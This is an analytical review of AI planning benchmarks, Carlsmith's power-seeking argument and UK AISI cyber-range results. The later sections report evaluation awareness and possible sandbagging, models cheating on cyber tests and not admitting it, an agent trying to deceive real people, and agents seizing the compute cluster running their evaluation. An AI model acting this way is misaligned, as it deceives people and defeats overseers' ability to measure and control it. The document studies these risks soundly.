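| | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | $8,314 ± $1,084 |
| | GLM-5.3 | $8,164 ± $787 |

Andon Labs fitted a straight line to the results of the models that set a new record and found a gain of $822 a month. The line accounts for 95% of the variation (R² = 0.95), but this is only weak evidence of smooth progress. A series of records can only go up, so a straight line will often fit one fairly well even if progress comes in bursts.

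The gains from one model to the next are uneven. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by $245, far less than the margin of error. GPT-6 Astra then beat Opus 5 by $4,333, or about five months of growth at the average rate. Still, the largest gain in the table, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, is 61%, much smaller than the first reasoning models' gain on Mystery Blocksworld.

Andon Labs found that the best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and bought stock at good prices, by bargaining or finding better suppliers. A higher balance may therefore reflect stamina and negotiating skill as much as better planning.

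### Five hundred days at a software company

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. For 500 simulated days, the agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients, using 34 tools and a database of 19 tables. The run ends early if the company's cash falls below zero.

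The agent can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay. It has to infer both from cancellations, support tickets and posts on a simulated social network. The agent pays costs immediately, but the resulting revenue may take weeks to arrive. A competitor keeps raising customers' expectations, partly in response to the agent's improvements.

Chen and colleagues use fixed rules to decide almost everything that happens in their simulation. They wanted to avoid a weakness they saw in Vending-Bench, where a language model plays the suppliers and can reward an agent for unrealistic promises.

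Each model had three runs. The table gives some of the results from the revised version of the paper.

| Player | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, no language model | $15,756,408 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12,630,078 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11,313,982 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,399,209 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,346 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $70,620 | 1 of 3 |
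| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $59,625 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,260 | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 |

The simple rule beat all sixteen models. It fixes prices and usage limits, concentrates advertising on a few customer groups and adjusts capacity to recent use. But the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because the researchers searched through many versions of the rule and kept the one that earned the most, while each agent had to work out the market during the run.

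Scores on this test are also unstable. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* gives results from the first version of the paper, in which Fable 5 reached $47.15 million, Opus 4.8 $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 $21.3 million. All three beat the rule. In the revised version, GPT-5.5's best run ended with $33,260, although the rule earned the same as before. Whatever changed between versions moved GPT-5.5's score by more than the gap between almost any two models in the table.

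GPT-5.6 Sol ended its best run with 340 times as much money as GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.8 with 34 times as much as Opus 4.7. These jumps between releases are so large partly because business growth compounds. A company that grows 3% a week for 500 days ends up about 8 times as large, and one that grows 6% a week ends up about 63 times as large. A modest improvement in management can thus produce a very large difference in final cash, much as a small gain in per-step accuracy can greatly raise the success rate on long plans.

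Luck also matters, because bankruptcy can't be undone. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million at one point in a run and lost nearly all of it. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs.

Chen and colleagues looked for habits that separated good runs from bad ones. Compared with random choice, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 put more of their advertising into the channel that worked best for each group, and three weaker models put in less. The two stronger models also forecast their cash four weeks ahead more accurately and used the word "if" more often in their notes. The researchers treat frequent use of "if" as a sign of planning for different scenarios. This measure is crude, but the notes do contain contingency plans.

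Long horizons are only part of the difficulty. In a 50-day version of the simulation, none of the models tested finished with more cash than it started with, though 50 days may be too short for some investments to pay off. Removing the competitor made the full simulation much easier. Results also depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to its task. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better in the researchers' minimal harness than in Claude Code and Codex, where they took far fewer actions.

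### A season of football bets

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had five models bet on the 2023–24 season of England's Premier League. Each model received past results, player statistics and bookmakers' odds, wrote its own prediction program, and had to place at least one bet on each of 120 matchdays. After each matchday, it saw the results and could change its approach.

The agent has to decide how much to stake as well as what to bet on. The test takes its name from the Kelly criterion, which gives the share of the bankroll to stake for the fastest long-run growth:

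*f* = (*rp* − (1 − *p*)) / *r*

Here *p* is the probability of winning and *r* is the profit on each pound staked if the bet wins. Suppose a winning bet makes a profit of £1.20 per pound and the agent puts its chance of winning at 50%. The formula gives a stake of 8.3% of the bankroll. If the true chance is 45%, the formula gives a negative number, which means the agent shouldn't bet at all. An agent that is only slightly overconfident can therefore lose money steadily while following the formula.

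Each of the five models lost money on average over its five runs. The strategy score in the table is the share of points each model earned on a 52-point checklist, which the researchers wrote with help from people who had worked at betting funds.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Strategy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 26.5% |
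| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 8.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 12.7% |

Bookmakers build a margin of about 5.3% into their odds, which makes them hard to beat. But agents could have kept their losses small, because the rules allowed bets of a penny. An agent that bet one penny per matchday would have risked £1.20 of its £220 starting bankroll, or about half a per cent, and would have finished ahead of every model's average. One GPT-5.4 run did switch to penny bets after the agent concluded that it had no advantage over the market.

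Many of the losses came from poor execution. In 7 of the 25 runs, the agent wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes but never used it. In 8 runs, the agent declared its task complete while the season was still going. Kimi K2.5 once accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on a single match.

Other failures had more to do with planning. In 22 runs, the agent had no general method for teams newly promoted from a lower division, for which it had little recent data. Agents that kept revising their approach lost 11.1% on average, while those that never did lost 70.0%. The stronger models also revised more, so revision may not explain the whole difference. Giving Opus 4.6 a research report and more than 30 papers on prediction and betting did not improve its results.

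The test has not yet measured growth over time, because all five models were current in the spring of 2026, when Grady and colleagues published their results.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in late March 2026, shows the clearest jump. The agent faces a turn-based game with no instructions. It has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win. At least two people with no special training solved each of the 135 games, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. That spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

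The foundation studied 160 of their runs. The models often identified what a single action did but couldn't combine such facts into an understanding of how the game worked. In one game, Opus 4.7 had learned by the sixth step how to rotate a container and how to pour paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container first. Models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout. When a false theory happened to get them through the first level, they kept using it in the second.

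In most of these failures, the models hadn't worked out what their actions did, so classical planning couldn't begin. GPT-5.5 also sometimes found the right idea but couldn't settle on it and act, which is closer to a planning problem.

GPT-6 Astra did much better a few months later. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its scores in two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to compress long conversations.

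| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's score depended more on memory than on extra thinking. With OpenAI's memory features, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting, but in the standard harness it scored only 62.7% even at maximum effort. A researcher who saw only the standard scores might have blamed weak planning for the 37-point shortfall from a perfect score.

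With the memory features, Astra at maximum effort also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model that understands a game's mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even after they could solve the games.

That pattern could make steady progress look abrupt, because a model that slowly gets better at inferring rules may score near zero on a game until it can infer all of them. But ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change", and scores did jump from under 1% to at least 62.7% in a few months.

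The timing of the jump is less clear. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so comparing GPT-5.5 with Astra skips a generation. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho that scored 100% on the public demonstration games on 29 July 2026, before OpenAI released Astra. Tycho can create a program that simulates the game, test it against what has happened so far and use it to plan. Outsiders can study the public games but not the semi-private set on which ARC Prize scored Astra, so the results aren't directly comparable. Tycho's score does suggest that suitable software could already get much of this ability out of earlier models.

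Astra can build such software itself. In another harness, where it could run code, it wrote separate programs for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added rules for combat and the patrols' movements. Once it had worked out the rules, the game was much like a classical planning problem, and a search program could plan the moves.

### Work that no program can easily score

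Most of the tests on which models have improved fastest have answers that a program can check. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found was concentrated in programming and mathematics and may not extend to work that is harder to check.

METR's November 2026 report, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks of that harder kind. Newsroom America, relaying an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

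Scoring arguments takes judgement but not much planning. Designing an evaluation is a better test of planning, because the designer has to anticipate how models will behave and which results would be informative. It is also an unusual task to learn, because nobody can tell immediately whether a design is good. These results show a weakness, but they all come from a single date, so they can't show whether it is changing over time.

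An earlier METR experiment falls in between, because success is easy to measure but there is no known way to achieve it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimates that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 of human work, much of it spent on ideas that fail.

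Each agent could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR then calculated the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Its estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, and agents are cheaper than people only below that budget. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original. Agents went from no real progress to some within a year, but these few results on one task can't show whether the improvement was smooth or abrupt.

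### Research work inside OpenAI

Data on real work come from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long they would probably take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning still accounted for a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

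The November update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. Results also varied with the kind of work. Agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

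In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses such figures to argue that benchmarks are badly misleading. He puts the time horizon at an 80% success rate at about 9 minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Projections from benchmark scores are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one. He also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections did.

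Part of the gap arises because the people METR times are new to the project. Naam grants that specialists might be up to ten times faster, and a tenfold difference would reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. Absolute horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

The slow growth needs a different answer, because a constant timing error would leave the growth rate unchanged. Here the best reply is that growth depends on the success rate one chooses. METR's S-shaped curve, drawn through OpenAI's two figures for each month, gives these rough horizons:

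| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, which is close to METR's doubling time of 131 days since 2023. The 80% horizon hardly changes. The same data produce both trends because success rose more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. These estimates rest on only two points per month, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. But they suggest how Naam can be right that the length of tasks agents complete reliably has barely increased, even though agents now complete much longer tasks than in March.

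The mix of tasks may have changed too. OpenAI found that researchers increasingly give agents longer and higher-level work, which could keep success rates down even as they improve. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to do themselves, which would raise the rates.

Cotra, writing months before Naam, gives reason to doubt that task length is what limits agents in real work. She points to agents that built a web browser or a C compiler, or converted a large game to another system, projects that would take people weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but the agents knew exactly what they had to produce. If an agent can build a compiler but fails at a one-hour request from a colleague, it probably has trouble working out what the colleague wants, or lacks knowledge that nobody has written down.

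Naam's argument is therefore strongest against the claim that a long benchmark horizon means agents can work unsupervised. It is weaker evidence that progress on real work is slow, because success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, which is fast by most standards.

### Do puzzle scores predict these results?

There seems to be no published correlation between scores on classical planning puzzles and scores on these open-ended tests. Few models have been tested on both. The table shows the overlap between four tests. For the hardest Petri nets, it uses the scores at extra-high effort.

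| Model | Sliding puzzles | Petri nets | Vending-Bench 2 | CEO-Bench, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra (OpenAI) | 100% | – | $15,515 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | – | – | $12.6 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 71.7% | $11,182 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 77.8% | $9,619 | $11.3 million |
| Grok 4.6 | – | 56.5% | $9,047 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 50.7% | $7,343 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | – | – | $59,625 |

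The tests mostly rank the models in the same order. Four models have scores on both the Petri net test and Vending-Bench 2, and only GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 swap places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. At high rather than extra-high effort, the two rankings match exactly, which would happen by chance one time in 24 with four models. The rankings also match for the three models with scores on both the sliding puzzles and CEO-Bench, but that would happen by chance one time in six. The two Astra scores may come from different versions of the model.

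Gemini 3.1 Pro is the main counterexample. It solved more of the 360 competition problems than any other model or planner in that study, but in KellyBench it lost its whole bankroll in at least one run, came fourth of five, and had the lowest strategy score. The mismatch is large, but it is only one case, because no other model from the competition study was tested on KellyBench.

Agreement between rankings wouldn't show that puzzle planning helps a model run a business, because newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. If such a general index predicts performance on long tasks, many individual abilities will appear to predict that performance too, including some that contribute nothing to it.

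A stronger test would compare models of similar general ability that differ in planning, or improve one model's planning and see whether its business results also improve. The training experiments with Qwen and Gemma came closest to such a test, but planning scores and tool use moved in opposite directions, and running a simulated business requires both planning and tool use.

### How fast has open-ended planning improved?

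The improvement from Claude Opus 4.7 to GPT-6 Astra looks moderate on Vending-Bench 2 but abrupt on ARC-AGI-3. The balance in the simulated vending-machine business rose by 42%, while the score on the unfamiliar games rose from 0.18% to 62.7% or more.

Neither result measures planning alone. The leap on ARC-AGI-3 probably came more from inferring and remembering the rules than from finding a sequence of actions once the rules were known. In Vending-Bench 2, a model can raise its balance by bargaining better, even if it plans no differently. Andon Labs' series is still the best evidence for steady growth, because it covers many models and averages five runs for each.

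The other tests have too few observations to show whether improvement was smooth or abrupt. KellyBench and METR's judgement tasks each cover only one point in time. CEO-Bench covers several generations of models, but its scores vary so much between runs that three runs per model are too few to distinguish a jump from luck. OpenAI's figures show a large gain between March and October, but two dates are not enough to tell whether it was gradual.

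The evidence therefore supports a rapid rise in what agents can do in unfamiliar and uncertain settings, but it does not show whether their planning improved smoothly or abruptly. To find out, researchers would have to run several generations of models through the same simulation, many times each and with the same memory and tools. They would also need to record separately whether an agent understood its situation, chose a good plan and carried it out. KellyBench's researchers did some of this by reading through the runs, and found agents that had written the right staking formula but never used it.

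## From planning scores to dangerous agency

Even a precise record of a model's planning ability would leave open how dangerous the model is, because an AI system would need other abilities too before it could pursue harmful aims effectively. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith lists them in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which examines the case that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. His argument starts from the premise that people will be able to build systems that meet three conditions:

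- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and executes plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

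Meeting all three conditions wouldn't be enough to make a system dangerous. Carlsmith's other premises concern the incentives to build such systems, the difficulty of giving them safe objectives, and whether their power-seeking would grow into a catastrophe. In 2021 he put the chance that the whole argument holds at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

### What a Blocksworld plan shows

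Carlsmith's standard example of agentic planning is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The traveller knows roughly what each action will lead to and picks actions that serve the objective. Carlsmith counts a system as an agentic planner if this description fits it well enough to predict what it does, whatever algorithm it uses.

A valid Blocksworld plan shows part of this, but only in a small world that the puzzle fully describes. A reasoning model that tries "stack A on B", detects that A now blocks B, and starts again is comparing actions by their consequences.

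The puzzle gives no evidence of lasting aims, but Carlsmith doesn't require them for agentic planning. A system can count as an agentic planner even if it has an objective only while it works on a task someone has set. One of his examples is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game such as chess and uses it to plan its moves. Language models could therefore qualify even if they want nothing when left alone.

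He does exclude systems that merely generate plans. A text predictor that completes the phrase "an excellent business plan" doesn't qualify unless it produces the plan to further some objective. A Blocksworld answer is hard to classify by this test. An ordinary language model may just be writing the likeliest next words. Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning models for reaching the goal, so it is more natural to say that they pick moves for their results. The agents in METR's tasks are clearer cases, because they act on their plans and change them when something fails.

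The block-moving puzzle doesn't test strategic awareness. Carlsmith counts a system as strategically aware if it could say, about as well as people can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off, and if it uses that knowledge when it plans. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, doesn't qualify because it models only the board. A language model has been trained on plenty of text about computing power and off switches, but it doesn't need any of that to move blocks, so its score isn't evidence for or against strategic awareness.

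### Do jointly necessary abilities create a threshold?

If a system needs all three abilities at once, danger could appear suddenly even though each one improves gradually. To put rough numbers on this, let each ability be the probability that it is good enough when a harmful attempt depends on it. If the three are independent, the chance that an attempt has everything it needs is their product:

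P = planning × capability × awareness

An alternative model sets P equal to the weakest of the three. The numbers below are invented, but they show how the two models differ.

| Planning | Capability | Awareness | Product | Weakest ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.2 |
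| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.9 |

When all three abilities rise from 0.5 to 0.9, their product rises from 0.125 to 0.73. This resembles the way small gains per step raise the success rate on whole plans, but the effect is mild with only three factors, since each ability has to rise from 0.46 to 0.97 to take the product from 0.1 to 0.9. With ten abilities, a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 in each would take the product from 0.001 to 0.35. How sharp the threshold looks therefore depends on how finely someone divides the list of abilities, and "advanced capability" alone could cover a dozen skills.

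The argument for a threshold also depends on the abilities rising together. If planning goes from 0.5 to 0.95 while the other two stay at 0.2, the product rises only from 0.02 to 0.038, and even perfect planning would bring it only to 0.04. In the weakest-ability model, the same gain in planning has no effect.

Once planning is strong, any gain in capability or awareness immediately raises the danger in the product model, so a safety team has to watch both. In the weakest-ability model, by contrast, raising capability from 0.2 to 0.9 makes no difference until awareness also improves, and then the danger rises as fast as awareness does. In both models, further progress on puzzles hardly affects the danger. But strong planning removes one obstacle, and when only one other remains, a jump in that ability is enough to make the danger jump too.

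The two models are closely related, because the weakest ability gives the highest value P can have and the product is one of the possible values below it. Suppose each of three abilities is good enough half the time. If all three fall short on the same occasions, an attempt has everything it needs half the time, which is the weakest-ability answer. If they fall short independently, this happens one time in eight, which is the product. If they mostly fall short on different occasions, it may never happen. For three abilities at 0.9, P has to be between 0.7 and 0.9, so the choice of model matters little.

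A low value of P is also less reassuring if an agent can easily make many attempts. At 2% per attempt, a hundred independent attempts would produce at least one success 87% of the time. This calculation might apply to an attacker probing many company networks, but it applies poorly to an attempt to seize control of a country, since people would respond to the first failure.

### Where independence fails

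Carlsmith's conditions of advanced capability and strategic awareness overlap. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* assumes that a system better than the best humans at military, business and political strategy could also model power accurately. If so, a system with advanced capability in strategy would also have strategic awareness. The same doesn't follow for a system whose advanced capability is in hacking or chemistry.

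Abilities also tend to improve together, because larger models and better training help with most tasks, so the table row where only planning improves is artificial. That row is more realistic for puzzle planning if companies train directly on puzzles, and Qwen's planning scores did rise while its tool use got worse.

People and software can supply an ability that an AI system lacks. Someone who misuses the system brings their own aims and understanding of power, and a classical planner can do the searching. In such cases the system doesn't need all three abilities itself, so multiplying them together understates the risk when one is very low.

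The most awkward dependence is between ability and willingness. Carlsmith's later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, considers AI systems that would try to take over only if this were a rational choice for them, which requires at least some realistic chance of success. Suppose a system with harmful aims acts only when it judges its chance to be above 50%, and judges correctly. If that chance is the product of three equal abilities, the system would do nothing until each ability reached about 0.79, and then it would start trying. This is a true threshold, with no earlier failed attempts to serve as a warning. Current models are less restrained than this. AI agents have broken rules in tests where they had little chance of success, so developers at least have those cases to study.

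### Counting steps in simulated cyber attacks

Cyber attacks provide the best evidence on how such abilities combine, since breaking into a company's systems takes many different skills over a long series of actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges to measure this. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on a 32-step attack on a company network. With a limit of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8.

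Each generation of models completed more steps than the one before on the same budget. No run completed all 32, so only the step count showed this progress. But the steps aren't equally hard. The best single run completed 22 steps, which would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole task.

Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. That is more than double Opus 4.6's average, but the token budgets may have differed. AISI has used up to 100 million tokens in its range tests, and its earlier study found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%. With a 59% gain, Opus 4.6 would have averaged about 16 steps, and the rise to 22 would be about 40%.

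The change was more abrupt on AISI's other early range, which simulates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. In the February results, even the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never got past the third. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The same version finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. With only ten attempts each time, the improvement on the 32-step attack could be luck. Still, a plot of scores against release dates would miss progress between two versions of one model.

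AISI also measures cyber time horizons, at an 80% success rate and with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI doesn't know whether these results are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. It can't tell from its tasks, because only six take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

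Scores on single tasks rose less dramatically than results on whole attacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives these pass rates on AISI's expert-level tasks:

| Model | Single expert-level tasks | 32-step attack completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 |

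Before Mythos Preview, no model had completed the 32-step attack. A gain of about 20 percentage points on single tasks therefore accompanied a change from never finishing the attack to sometimes finishing it. We would expect something like this from both the product and the formula for multi-step plans, so we don't need a sudden new ability to explain the first complete attacks.

### A hardened network

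AISI's newest range is harder to explain that way. Zero Energy simulates a company with stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

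Tests of separate skills had shown a much smaller gap. The security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Multiplying the three scores gives 41% for the older model and 52% for the newer one, while the weakest score rises by only one point. Neither change is close to the one on Zero Energy, where the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. The comparison is rough because the skill scores come from a different set of tests, but the mismatch is large enough to be informative.

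Compounding could explain some of it. Excluding evasion, the older model's scores multiply to 80%, and an attack that needed that combination ten times in a row would succeed about 11% of the time. An average over many tasks also obscures performance on the hardest ones, which an attack on a hardened network may require. Or the newer models may have gained an ability that the separate tests don't measure. AISI's technical report, as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), says the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. None of AISI's earlier ranges had produced this behaviour.

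The flat evasion score may not have mattered, because the range had automated protection but no security team watching and responding. Help Net Security lists other features that made the test easier than a real attack: AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections, the network was small, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Against alert defenders, evasion could well be the models' weakest ability, and the two generations look almost the same on it.

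Zero Energy is still closer to open-ended planning than any puzzle. The models received an objective and had to work out the rest, which took GPT-6.2 Astra a median of 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. OpenAI uses a similar standard in cybersecurity, where a model can reach the highest level of concern, "Critical", by devising and carrying out new strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", and said in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out "Critical" for Astra, which was then unreleased.

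These results don't isolate planning. An attacker also needs detailed knowledge of operating systems and cryptography, and AISI's scores don't show how much of the improvement came from knowing more and how much from choosing better actions.

### Do models understand their own situation?

Strategic awareness is harder to score than hacking. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) instead uses situational awareness, which means that a system can identify itself as an AI system and tell whether it is in training or in use. Developers can test this more easily, mostly by checking whether a model can detect that it is being evaluated.

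The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on the model, includes such a test. Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These differences are modest, and much smaller than the leap on Zero Energy.

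The rate of evaluation awareness depends heavily on how it is defined. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, but considering the possibility is a much weaker criterion than acting on it. Cheema also complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction.

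Recognising a test is only a small part of what Carlsmith means. A model could recognise an exam from its artificial wording without understanding how more computing power would help it, and a model with a very good understanding of power might be fooled by a realistic test. The figures therefore show that models have some awareness of their circumstances, but provide little evidence about whether they use it to plan for power.

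Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes the company's 2026 risk report, which warns that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers think and could deliberately underperform on them. This makes scores on dangerous abilities harder to trust, because a low score could mean that the model lacks the ability or is hiding it. Planning puzzles such as block stacking have the same problem in principle, although a model has less reason to underperform on them.

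### Harmful behaviour without lasting aims

Neither the product nor the weakest-ability model includes a term for a system's goals, and AISI has some evidence that these vary separately from ability. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI gave five leading models 475 test runs each, and all five tried to cheat. Stronger models were not more likely to cheat. AISI thinks the rate depends more on how a company trains and aligns its model. With only five models, the test could have missed a weak link between ability and cheating, but it would probably have revealed a strong one.

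An incident during AISI's tests in 2026 suggests that being given a task can be enough to lead an agent to attempt deception. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs, with internet access deliberately switched on. An agent with a difficult objective kept trying different ways to reach it, including attempts to deceive real people. In a statement quoted in Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, AISI says nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI accepts that its set-up partly enabled the behaviour, because configuration mistakes had made the task appear to the agents to have no legitimate solution.

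This fits Carlsmith's decision not to require lasting aims. The agent's objective came from the test and would have ended with it, but the agent caused harm that nobody intended by pursuing it persistently.

That is a long way from seeking power over people in general. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, discusses a more serious case in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster that ran their evaluation. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes the episode as following almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't come to see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

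### Two readings of the planning gains

Some people think the rise in planning scores removes a main reason to believe that dangerous agency is distant. In 2021, Carlsmith thought that existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. As late as the summer of 2024, a sceptic could point out that the best language models solved almost no Mystery Blocksworld puzzles. Sceptics can no longer make that argument, and anyone who thought dangerous agency was distant mainly because they believed language models couldn't plan should now be much less confident.

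But we can't infer much about the size of the remaining obstacles from the removal of one, and puzzle scores may exaggerate how much planning has improved elsewhere. The cyber ranges are much better grounds for concern, because a model needs more than one strong skill to complete them. The Blocksworld results add little to the conclusion we could draw from Zero Energy alone.

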